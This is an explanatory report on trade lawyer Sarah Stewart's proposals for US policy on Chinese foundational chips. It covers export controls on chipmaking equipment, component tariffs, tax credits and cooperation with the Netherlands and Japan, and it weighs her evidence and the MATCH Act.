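# Sarah Stewart on semiconductor export controls and US-China technology competition

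## Stewart's career and the export controls she wants to change

Sarah V. Stewart is an American trade lawyer and former trade negotiator who runs Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank in Washington. Much of her recent work concerns the rivalry between the United States and China over semiconductors, the chips used in nearly all electronic equipment. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them) to keep China from buying or making the most advanced chips, including those used to train and run large AI models. Stewart supports those controls but thinks they leave out too much. In *Dominance by Design*, her written testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Stewart (2025) argued that the United States should also restrict the machines China buys to make older kinds of chip. She wants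 the Netherlands and Japan to do the same, and wants tariffs, tax credits and disclosure rules to accompany the controls.

### Career

According to her official biography, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Sarah Stewart*, Stewart began as a trade attorney at the Law Offices of Stewart and Stewart, where she spent more than five years representing US manufacturers and their workers, mainly in steel. Such work usually involves arguing that subsidised or underpriced imports have injured a domestic industry. She makes a similar argument about chips, and draws the parallel with steel herself in the 2025 testimony.

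She then held legal and policy posts at the Humane Society of the United States and its international arm, according to an older biography, the National Security Institute's *Sarah V. Stewart*. From 2013 to 2018 she worked at the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade agreements, and rose to deputy assistant trade representative for environment and natural resources. There she led the talks on the environment chapters of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement and the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a pact with the European Union that the two sides never concluded. This experience is relevant to her chip proposals because they depend on persuading allied governments to cooperate, though she was negotiating environmental rules and not technology.

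Stewart next led Amazon's public policy work on US trade policy and export controls. This is the first job in either biography that deals directly with export controls, and she did it for a company that has to comply with them. Neither biography lists a post at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most of these rules. Her background is in trade law and negotiation, and the remedies she proposes tend to come from those fields too.

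### Silverado Policy Accelerator

Dmitri Alperovitch and Maureen Hinman founded Silverado Policy Accelerator in 2020 and launched it publicly in February 2021. Alperovitch co-founded the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, was its chief technology officer, and also invests in technology companies, according to the National Security Institute's *Dmitri Alperovitch*. Silverado describes itself as bipartisan and says its mission is to advance American prosperity and competitiveness. "Accelerator" refers to its method, borrowed from venture capital, in which staff research a problem, draft a policy, gather support for it and push for its adoption. Silverado publishes figures on Chinese chips and also advocates policy on them.

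Silverado Policy Accelerator (2022) listed US competitiveness in the "Global Chips Race" among its continuing projects in a letter marking the first anniversary of its launch. Its main study of the chip industry, *Foundational Fabs* (October 2023), which Stewart co-wrote, examined how Chinese state policy had expanded the country's chip industry. Silverado then published regular counts of China's imports of chipmaking machines and, in October 2026, a report on silicon carbide wafers, a material for power electronics. Stewart's 2025 testimony cites *Foundational Fabs* more often than any other work, so much of the testimony's evidence comes from Silverado itself.

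Silverado's donors are not public. Grants and contributions made up $1.38 million of its $1.39 million in revenue in 2022, according to a summary of its tax filing at Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. Revenue reached $3.1 million in 2024, according to Lucido's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc*. Neither summary names a donor, nor does Silverado's description of itself, and US law does not require a charity of its type to publish donors' names. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the donors include chip or equipment companies, some of which would gain from Stewart's proposals and some of which would lose.

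### How chip production works

Engineers design a chip's circuit with specialised software and send the plans to a fabrication plant, or fab. The fab builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it (a step called lithography) and etch away the unwanted material. Other plants then cut the wafer into chips, test them and seal them in packages. Some companies do all of this, some only design chips, and others, called foundries, only fabricate chips to order.

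No country dominates every stage. The shares below come from the industry figures that Stewart assembled.

| Stage | Measure | United States | China | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Revenue, 2022 | 51% | 6–8% | South Korea 13%, EU 10% |
| Chipmaking equipment | Revenue, 2022 | 47% | At most 9% | Japan 26%, EU 18% |
| Fabrication | Capacity, projected for end of 2025 | 9% (all the Americas) | 30% | Taiwan 17%, South Korea 16% |
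| Assembly, testing, packaging | Capacity | 3% | 30% | Taiwan 28%, Southeast Asia about 20% |

The revenue rows count companies by headquarters, while the capacity rows count plants by location. This difference matters most for equipment. Stewart notes in a footnote that US factories produced only $13.8 billion of chipmaking machinery in 2022, against worldwide equipment revenue of $108 billion. Some equipment is counted under other statistical headings, but the gap suggests that American companies make a good part of their machines abroad. A control that applied only to goods exported from the United States would not cover those machines.

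Chips also differ by generation. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process with a figure in nanometres, and a smaller figure means more transistors in the same area and more computation for the same electricity. Stewart calls chips made at 28 nanometres or larger "foundational"; others call them "legacy" or "mature". They are used in cars, medical devices and missile guidance, and she puts them at 70 percent of the industry's capacity between 2023 and 2027. Advanced chips come from the newest processes. Grebe (2026), a senior vice president at Intel, told Congress that more than 90 percent of leading-edge logic production (chips that calculate rather than store data) is in Taiwan. The two kinds are mostly complements, since nearly every product with an advanced chip also needs foundational ones. An AI server, for example, needs simple chips to manage its power.

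### How US export controls work

An American company that wants to sell an etching machine to a chip factory in China must first classify the machine by comparing its specifications with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. Goods under US jurisdiction that are not on the list are classed as EAR99 and generally need no licence. In *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, Cinelli (2024) called classification the foundation of every licensing decision, because a mistake in it undermines every later step. Giovanna Cinelli is an export-control lawyer and, like Stewart, a fellow of the National Security Institute at George Mason University.

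The company then checks whether the machine needs a licence for the country, buyer and use involved. If it does, and no standing exception applies, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval or denial, but officials can decide against either presumption. They can license a sale they were inclined to refuse by attaching conditions, such as requiring the buyer to report how it uses the goods.

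Two further instruments widen the reach of the list. The first, the Entity List, names particular foreign companies and institutions. For some of them, sellers need a licence to supply anything under US jurisdiction, even EAR99 goods; for others, they need one only for certain items. A listed company can still lawfully receive American goods if BIS grants the licence.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. If a Japanese company builds a machine in Japan using American technology that the rule covers, it needs a licence from Washington to sell the machine to the buyers or countries the rule names, even if the machine never enters the United States. BIS used this power in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips that foreign foundries made with American tools. Allied governments dislike the rule, and Stewart treats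 it as a fallback for when persuasion fails.

### The chip rules since 2018

Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia* traces the chip-related controls to restrictions on equipment sales in 2018, under the first Trump administration. The present system dates from October 2022, when BIS began requiring licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of equipment for Chinese fabs that make logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips past set thresholds. The stated reason was China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use such items in ways that threaten US security. A fab working at 28 nanometres fell outside the thresholds, a gap Stewart wants to close.

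BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since. In October 2023 it tightened the chip thresholds after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had produced versions for China that fell just under the old ones. It issued corrections in April 2024. Cinelli saw the sequence as a case study in reactive rulemaking, in which BIS responded each time to a problem that had already appeared, with high compliance costs for companies and government. In December 2024 BIS added more types of equipment and applied the foreign direct product rule to some machines made abroad, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

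The direction of US policy became less clear in 2025. The second Trump administration dropped a January rule that would have limited AI-chip exports to most of the world. In August it let Nvidia sell the H20, a reduced chip, to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a deal that Schneider (2025) discussed with two chip-policy specialists in *EMERGENCY POD*. In September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then in November suspended the change for a year as part of a truce with Beijing over rare earths, metals that China had begun to withhold. Until then, Washington had not usually been willing to trade away export controls. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, discussed in TaiwanPlus' *How Export Controls Became Washington’s Favorite National Security Tool* why such deals were unprecedented.

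By the spring of 2026, members of Congress were trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill. The AI Overwatch Act would require notice to Congress before exports of advanced AI chips, and the MATCH Act would widen the equipment controls and press allies to adopt equivalent ones. S&P Global reported in April that lawmakers were also asking whether BIS could handle its existing work. The controls are strictest on the most advanced lithography machines, which China cannot buy at all. Controls on AI chips have become negotiable, and those on equipment for making foundational chips are light.

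### Positions before 2025

Stewart's first substantial statement on chips was about subsidies. In February 2022, Congress was preparing to spend $52 billion on domestic chip manufacturing under the CHIPS Act. In *How Congress Can Ensure CHIPS Act Funding Advances National Security Interests*, Kilcrease and Stewart (2022) warned against giving the industry money without conditions. Emily Kilcrease, a former deputy assistant trade representative, directs the economic security programme at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

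They wanted Congress to begin with an independent projection of US chip needs and world supply over five, ten and twenty years. New fabs take years to build, so money allocated to fix the shortages of 2022 could easily fail to address those of 2030. Each application would then have to pass a "strategic benefit test". The Commerce Department would ask whether the country needed that type of chip made at home, whether allies could supply it securely, and whether the applicant was on balance shifting investment and know-how towards the United States and away from adversaries. To help the department answer the last question, applicants would confidentially disclose their operations in adversary countries and any subsidies from those countries. They reasoned that a company subsidised by both the United States and China might use American money to take American technology to China.

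Kilcrease and Stewart proposed using a "necessary offset evaluation" to set the size of each grant. An industry-supported report had found that a fab cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in competing countries, and that foreign subsidies explained 40 to 70 percent of the difference. On those figures, a plant that costs $10 billion abroad would cost $13 billion in the United States, with subsidies accounting for $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion of the gap. Kilcrease and Stewart wanted the government to check such figures itself, subtract any other incentives the company received, account for American advantages such as strong intellectual property protection, and cap the grant at the result. They also wanted funded plants to survive afterwards without support, partly to distinguish the American programme from China's.

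Congress attached a China condition to the money. According to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, a funded company may not materially expand chipmaking in countries of concern for ten years. This rule has the same aim as the strategic benefit test but is blunter, because it bans such expansion outright instead of weighing each firm's plans.

The essay does not propose export controls. It also treats foreign supply as less of a risk than Stewart did later. It argues that "Complete self-sufficiency is neither a realistic nor a necessary goal" and that chips from allies would often do just as well. By 2025 she was recommending tariffs on the chip content of goods from any country that Chinese action could disrupt, arguing that demand would otherwise move from China to its neighbours rather than to the United States.

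In October 2022, days after the first big chip rule, Stewart and Alperovitch interviewed Wolf on Silverado's podcast, Geopolitics Decanted. The summary of the episode, *How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector*, describes the new controls as "crippling" Chinese chip companies and as a major step towards deterring an invasion of Taiwan. It does not attribute either judgement to Stewart, so the episode shows little more than her interest in the controls.

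### The June 2025 testimony

Stewart set out her full programme on 5 June 2025 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, at a hearing on China's hold over supply chains. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China and make recommendations, but it is not a congressional committee and cannot vote to advance a bill. Stewart's other listed testimony on chips and supply chains, in May 2024 and March 2025, went to USTR, her former employer. Alperovitch, rather than Stewart, was the Silverado witness before the House select committee on China in April 2026, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado Co-Founder Dmitri Alperovitch Testifies Before U.S. House Select Committee*.

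Her written statement has four parts. She first argues that foundational chips matter to national security, then describes the Chinese state's support for its chip industry, then its effect on prices and market shares elsewhere, and ends with recommendations under the heading "Build, Protect, Promote".

"Build" means adding fabs in the United States, chiefly by extending a tax credit for chip manufacturing for at least ten years and widening it to cover materials such as silicon carbide. "Protect" combines a revived safeguard against surges of Chinese imports, tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and component tariffs, which apply only to the value of the chips inside an imported product. "Promote" means raising demand for American chips by requiring importers to find out where the chips in their goods come from and charging less duty on products that contain American ones.

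Export controls are one remedy among several, and Stewart argues that the remedies will achieve more as a package than if Congress took them up one at a time. A tax credit can get a fab built, but the fab can then lose its customers to cheap subsidised chips. A component tariff could win them back, but customs officers cannot charge it while importers do not know whose chips they are importing. In a 2024 BIS survey, half the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries. Equipment controls work earlier in the supply chain than any of these measures, because they stop chipmaking machines from reaching China, whereas tariffs and disclosure rules deal with Chinese chips that already exist.

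## Stewart's case on China's older-generation chips

US export controls mostly do not cover foundational chips. Stewart thinks this is a mistake, because a country that runs short of them cannot finish the products that contain its advanced chips. Alperovitch made the same point in his House testimony of April 2026, using the iPhone as an example, which he said has three advanced chips and 150 foundational ones. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby for domestic producers, reported his remarks.

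Stewart counts more than $50 billion in Chinese state funding from the first two rounds of the national chip investment fund (the Big Fund), $47 billion planned for the third, and about $45 billion in provincial funds, as well as cheap land and tax breaks. State bodies own more than 80 percent of the memory maker CXMT and more than 90 percent of its peer YMTC, and are among the main owners of SMIC and Hua Hong, the two largest Chinese foundries. She argues that companies with such backing can keep building fabs without expecting a profit, because their task is to gain market share. They can then make more chips than the world wants, so prices fall and private rivals elsewhere stop investing or close. Once customers have few other suppliers, Beijing can withhold chips, or threaten to, whenever Washington tightens its controls on advanced ones.

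Stewart had already made this case in testimony to USTR in March 2025. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Acts, Policies, and Practices Related to Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2025), which summarises the testimony, Beijing could also use its position in foundational chips to resist US measures against the theft of advanced chip technology.

### The comparison with steel and aluminium

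Stewart bases her model on older industries. When demand for steel falls, a private mill cuts production because it cannot sell at a loss for long. Chinese mills with state support kept producing, and even added capacity after the 2008 financial crisis, so they came out of the slump with a larger market share. China now has nearly half the world's crude steel capacity and more than half its primary aluminium capacity. Stewart compares current chip policy to denying China carbon fibre while letting it corner the market in aluminium, a comparison she credits to Alperovitch.

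China is not yet in that position in chips. It has about 30 percent of world fabrication capacity, and Stewart cites a forecast of only 32 percent in 2027. Chips are also less interchangeable than steel. A carmaker has to test and approve a particular chip for a particular part, so a cheaper new supplier wins customers more slowly, but a lost supplier is also hard to replace.

### How strong the evidence is

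Stewart's testimony cites a forecast that the supply of 22- and 28-nanometre chips will exceed demand by 230 percent by 2027. Taken literally, this means that fabs could make 3.3 chips for every one demanded, and about 70 percent of their capacity would be idle. Stewart credits the forecast to "industry data", but no footnote identifies who compiled them. The accompanying chart is titled "Worldwide Increase in Foundry Capacity and Demand", so the figure may compare growth in capacity with growth in demand. If demand rose from 100 to 110 while capacity rose from 100 to 133, capacity growth would exceed demand growth by 230 percent, but the surplus would be only 21 percent of demand. A surplus of that size would still push prices down. The 230 percent figure deserves little weight until its source is identified.

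Stewart concedes that further data on chip overcapacity are "not readily obtainable". She relies instead on China's published goals, such as 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025, and argues that Chinese companies can reach them only by producing more chips than buyers want. In *Notice of Action* (2025), USTR later counted more than 100 Chinese plans for the industry over 25 years. The last published market-share target was 56 percent of sales abroad and 80 percent at home. These plans are good evidence of Beijing's aims, but they cannot show how many chips will go unsold.

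The price evidence is better. In the 2024 BIS survey, 72 percent of the products for which companies had comparable prices were cheaper from Chinese foundries, but the median difference was only 10 percent. *Foundational Fabs* found gaps of 20 to more than 30 percent for some chips, using whatever prices sellers had published. The BIS figure is probably the better guide to the typical case. A 10 percent discount can win an order for a simple part, but cheaper construction and ordinary competition might explain much of a gap that small. Stewart herself attributes some Chinese gains to customers choosing to buy locally, which US export controls encourage.

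Her silicon carbide example is more dramatic but less reliable. She compares the $1,500 that the American company Wolfspeed charged for a six-inch wafer two years earlier with a current Chinese price of as little as $500. Both numbers come from one industry representative quoted in the trade press. Silicon carbide prices were falling over those two years, so the gap between the two sellers at any one time was probably smaller. Market shares are better evidence for her case, since Wolfspeed's fell from 53 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2024, while two Chinese companies reached 17 percent each. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy protection a few weeks after she testified, although weak demand had also hurt it.

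It is hard to say how much the United States depends on Chinese chips. In 2024 China supplied 5 percent of US chip imports by value but 34 percent by number. These figures imply average prices of about 14 cents for a Chinese chip and roughly $1.40 for one from elsewhere. Only 1.6 billion of the 15 billion Chinese parts were integrated circuits, and the rest included billions of diodes and transistors. The import shares also exclude Chinese chips inside imported phones, cars and appliances. Stewart thinks these are the larger part of the problem but admits they are difficult to count.

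### The Nexperia shortage

A shortage in late 2025 tested the claim about leverage. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the chips the company fabricates in Europe. By the end of October Honda had halted a car plant in Mexico, and other carmakers were warning of stoppages. Beijing began to let shipments through in November, and the Dutch government then suspended its order.

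So a shortage of cheap chips can stop the production of expensive goods within weeks, as Stewart had warned. But Beijing gained this power through a Chinese company's purchase of Nexperia and the location of the packaging plant, not, as she describes, because subsidised Chinese production had driven out rivals. Some of her remedies would not have addressed this. Nexperia fabricated the chips in Germany and Britain, so her component tariff, which assigns a chip to the country where it was fabricated, would not have counted them as Chinese. Her proposal for tax credits to bring other stages of chip production to the United States or its allies fits the case better.

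The shortage is weaker evidence that Beijing can use foundational chips to loosen US controls, partly because Beijing was responding to a Dutch decision. However, the September extension of the Entity List had covered Nexperia, and Washington suspended that extension in the November truce. The White House said China had committed to letting Nexperia's shipments resume. Rare earths were also part of the deal and probably mattered more than Nexperia's chips. The truce left the controls on advanced chips in place.

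### The remedies

Tax credits reduce the cost of building a fab. Stewart cites estimates that construction costs 37 to 50 percent more in the United States than in the main chip-producing countries, even though the machines cost about the same. The long extension she wants would help companies planning a fab, which need to know that the credit will still exist when they build. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent but kept the requirement that companies begin construction by the end of 2026.

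To protect those fabs, Stewart would revive the Section 421 safeguard. Congress created it in 2000, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, and it expired in 2013. It let the United States restrict imports from China that were rising fast enough to injure an American industry, or threaten to, and President Obama used it in 2009 to put tariffs on Chinese tyres. Stewart proposes five changes:

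- The Commerce Department or the International Trade Commission would continuously monitor Chinese exports, production and capacity, to give warning before a surge.
- Tariffs would also apply to goods from third countries where China invests heavily and which it uses as export platforms.
- An industry could prove a threat of disruption with less evidence.
- Washington would coordinate with allies, so that blocked goods did not simply flood their markets.
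- The government could also limit Chinese companies' access to US investment and public contracts.

A safeguard of this kind suits tyres better than chips. Direct imports of Chinese chips are small, so a surge inside finished goods might never appear in the trade statistics. An ordinary chip tariff also misses chips inside finished goods, and it can even put American factories at a disadvantage. A factory that imports a Chinese chip pays the duty, while a competitor abroad can put the same chip into a product and ship it to the United States without paying that duty.

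The component tariff would close this gap. If an imported appliance contained $20 of Chinese chips, a 50 percent component tariff would add $10, whatever the appliance was worth. Stewart's disclosure rule, a "Know Your Chip" law, would make the tariff collectable by requiring importers to learn where each chip in their products was designed and fabricated. The requirement would be phased in, starting where the risk is greatest. She points out that the government already requires importers to trace more than 1,100 species of seafood.

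Her last measure would lower the duty on products that contain US chips. Customs would multiply the value of those chips by a set number and subtract the result from the value on which the importer pays duty. In her example, a $100 product contains $10 of US chips and the multiplier is 4. Customs would subtract $40 and value the product at $60, so a 10 percent tariff would fall from $10 to $6.

The bonus can be strong enough to change what a manufacturer buys. Suppose equivalent Chinese chips cost $9, in line with the median price gap in the BIS survey. With Chinese chips, the manufacturer pays $9 for the chips and $9.90 in tariff on a $99 product, or $18.90. With American chips, it pays $10 for the chips and $6 in tariff, or $16. But at a tariff of 2 percent, the Chinese chips would be cheaper overall by about 20 cents. The bonus therefore works only on goods that already face a substantial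 tariff. It also grows with the price of the American chips, which gives companies a reason to overstate that price.

### Objections to the tariffs

American buyers would pay for much of this. The cost depends on which chips the component tariff covers, and Stewart does not limit the tariff to foundational chips. It would also apply to countries vulnerable to Chinese disruption, presumably including Taiwan, where chips that make up much of the value of an imported AI server are fabricated. Stan reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, estimated that a 25 percent chip tariff on data centres would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but the exposure is real. A tariff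 on foundational chips alone would cost far less, since most of them are so cheap.

Because the chips are so cheap, tracing them could also cost more than the tariff raises. If a washing machine contains $2 of Chinese chips, a 50 percent component tariff raises $1, and the importer could easily spend more than that finding out where dozens of tiny parts came from. Stewart's phased approach would help, particularly if it began with defence equipment, cars and medical devices, where knowing the supplier is useful even without a tariff. Extending the tariff to every cheap household appliance would be hard to justify.

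Stewart expects China to retaliate, and gives this as a reason to tax chips from other vulnerable countries too. Those taxes may help US fabs sell at home, but they do little for exports, which account for more than half of US production. In *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, Ma (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who doubted that tariffs alone could bring chip production back to the United States. The Chinese state owns Ma's newspaper, the Global Times, but Stewart shares the analysts' doubt, which is why she also wants tax credits.

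The meaning of overcapacity is also disputed. Stewart uses the US Treasury's definition, capacity "untethered from global demand", which requires a forecast of demand. USTR has used a simpler test, whether factories run below about 80 percent of capacity. Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026) traced that threshold to research on steel. World manufacturing runs at about 75 percent, so by this test there is a surplus almost everywhere, and the test cannot single out Chinese chips. Better data on chip prices and fab utilization would help Stewart's case more than another comparison with steel.

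### What the government did

The US government has accepted much of Stewart's diagnosis but few of her remedies. USTR found in December 2025 that China's drive to dominate the chip industry was unreasonable and burdened US commerce under Section 301, the law on unfair foreign trade practices. It then set the new tariff at zero until June 2027. According to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, the zero rate avoided disrupting the truce with Beijing. The investigation examined chips inside finished products, as Stewart wanted, but the tariff covers only loose chips, wafers and materials.

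The other investigation, under Section 232, concerned national security. It covered legacy chips, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, but the tariff that followed in January 2026 applies to a narrow group of advanced chips. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for data centres, research, startups and most other uses within the United States. It also describes a possible second phase, with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Stewart's bonus would instead reward importers for buying American chips.

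Later reports suggested a policy closer to a component tariff. The administration was considering chip tariffs on laptops, games consoles and servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy that would spare companies producing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

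| Tariff | Goods covered | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301, technology transfer | Chinese chips | 50% | Already in force in December 2025 |
| Section 301, chip industry | Chinese chips, wafers and materials | 0% | Rises on 23 June 2027 to a rate not yet set |
| Section 232 | Certain advanced chips from any country | 25%, with wide exemptions | Took effect in January 2026; broader tariffs under discussion in September |
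| Section 301, manufacturing overcapacity | Broad range of Chinese goods | 20% | Proposed in November 2026 |

The proposal in the last row followed a Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 that struck down the president's emergency tariffs. It covers 14 economies, with a 15 percent rate for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, argued that these tariffs would hurt efforts to solve global overcapacity. The rates also don't depend on whose chips a product contains, so a Korean appliance with American chips would be taxed at the same rate as one with Chinese chips. Stewart's bonus would change that, and higher tariffs would make it more valuable. At 15 percent, the importer in her example would save $6 instead of $4.

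## Stewart's case for restricting chipmaking equipment together with allies

China has the money to build new fabs but cannot yet fully equip them with Chinese-made machines. It imported $49.2 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than twice as much as Taiwan, the next largest importer. Stewart wants to use this dependence to slow Chinese production of foundational chips as well as advanced ones.

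### China's dependence on foreign machines

China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Bill to ban sale of key AI chipmaking equipment to China*, which summarises Stewart's comments to NBC News. Imports grew by an average of about 19 percent a year, but by only 4 percent in 2025. Import figures like these include machines for foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory fab in Xi'an, so they overstate what Chinese companies buy.

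Most of the alternatives to American machines come from US allies, since Japanese and European companies together earn almost as much from equipment as American ones. Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly from a low base. The 19 listed companies that Silverado tracks raised their revenue from $3.2 billion in 2021 to $9.1 billion in 2024, or about 42 percent a year. The 2024 figure was still less than a fifth of what China spent on imported equipment, though including unlisted toolmakers would raise the Chinese total.

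The quality gap is harder to measure. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told NBC in April 2026 that Chinese toolmakers were more than five years behind the leading companies. The blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted NBC's article in *Bill to ban sale of key AI chipmaking equipment to China*. The gap is widest in lithography, where the Dutch company ASML dominates the world market.

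Chipmaking machines also need frequent maintenance, so controls on parts and technical support would affect fabs that China has already equipped. China bought about $100 billion of foreign equipment in 2024 and 2025 alone, which a ban on new machines would not affect. American companies already face limits on servicing machines in China. Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told NBC that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron still serviced machines in Chinese fabs, and called this a major way around the controls.

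### Three proposals

Current controls mostly leave out equipment for making foundational chips. Stewart mainly proposes that the administration use its existing powers to control this equipment, along with the tools and parts that keep it running. She expects this to "inhibit or at least delay" China's expansion. Delay is more realistic, given how much equipment China already has.

She also suggests that Congress explicitly authorise the Commerce Department to block exports to China temporarily in "extraordinary circumstances". The power would apply where China was importing American equipment or technology to dominate part of a supply chain, and was using, or was likely to use, that dominance as a weapon. It would cover every sector in Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 industrial plan.

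Stewart's test would be a considerable change because it would be based on the buyer's market position. Officials deciding whether to control an item normally ask what it could do for a foreign military and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most BIS rules, describes unilateral controls on widely available goods as generally less effective. Under Stewart's test, an etching machine with no particular military value could need a licence because China was buying so many. The power resembles the Section 421 safeguard in reverse, since it would restrict the machines going into China to prevent a surge of goods coming out.

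Stewart intends the power for narrow use, but her description would allow broad use. Made in China 2025 covers ten sectors, including farm machinery and railway equipment. She sets no time limit and does not say what market share counts as domination. She also says the power would need allies' cooperation, but allies would have trouble copying it. EU law lets a member state add its own controls on dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch minister could defend a restriction on lithography machines for military chips on those grounds, but would find it much harder to defend one meant to protect other countries' chipmakers from Chinese competition.

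The last proposal would require toolmakers that receive federal money or tax credits to serve American and allied buyers before Chinese ones. It extends an idea from her 2022 essay with Kilcrease, that public money should come with conditions about China. It would have an effect only when a toolmaker had more orders than it could fill, and it would not cover foreign toolmakers that take no American subsidy. In 2025 the Senate included a similar rule for AI chips, the GAIN AI Act, in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

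### The Netherlands and Japan

Stewart argues that if the United States restricted foundational equipment without its allies, it would cede the market to Japanese and Dutch competitors. The effect would vary by machine. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron in etching and in depositing thin films, so a Chinese fab that lost its American supplier could often turn to the Japanese one. The United States has no comparable lithography machine to withhold.

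The Netherlands and Japan already have their own controls. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. It has required licences for the company's more advanced DUV machines since September 2023, and it added two older models in 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. But Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell to certain Chinese factories on the American blacklist, according to NBC, and have taken market share from American toolmakers as a result.

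Stewart would first negotiate with the allies, offering lower US tariffs on some of their exports. If they still refused to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, the administration could use the foreign direct product rule to block those sales. That threat is credible against ASML because it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

The tariff offer looks small beside what the Netherlands would give up. The United States imports a little over $30 billion of Dutch goods a year, so cutting tariffs on all of them by five percentage points would save about $1.5 billion, which exporters would share with their American customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the latest American bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, and the Dutch government also has security reasons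 to cooperate. Still, most of the tariff savings would go to companies other than ASML, and Washington would probably have to offer more.

In April 2026, Stewart again put cooperation first when she commented to NBC on a bill that would write into law a tool for use if allies did not agree. She wanted the United States to proceed as cooperatively as possible and hoped it would rarely have to use such "backstopping tools", but she thought it had to have them, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator.

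### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would ban sales to China of immersion DUV machines, which print sharper patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and of the tools that etch those patterns. Officials would have 60 days to identify other machines that China could not easily replace. The bill would also name five Chinese companies in statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong would be among the companies losing access to a much wider range of equipment.

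The allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Under Stewart's plan, the administration could choose whether and when to take this step. In her remark to NBC, she supported having a fallback but did not endorse a fixed deadline or a requirement to act once the deadline passed.

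The bill also serves a different purpose from her testimony. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the revised text that Baumgartner offered in committee, states concerns about AI, military power and the equipment used to make advanced chips. It would still affect some foundational chips, because fabs use immersion machines at 28 nanometres and Hua Hong mainly makes foundational chips. A Chinese fab working at 65 nanometres or larger could probably still buy most of the equipment it needed, unless it belonged to a named company.

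The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. In June Baumgartner submitted another version to the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House will debate. The text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require officials to report on their talks with allies within 120 days of enactment. If the final law kept both that report and the 150-day deadline, Congress would have a month to respond to failing talks before the wider controls followed.

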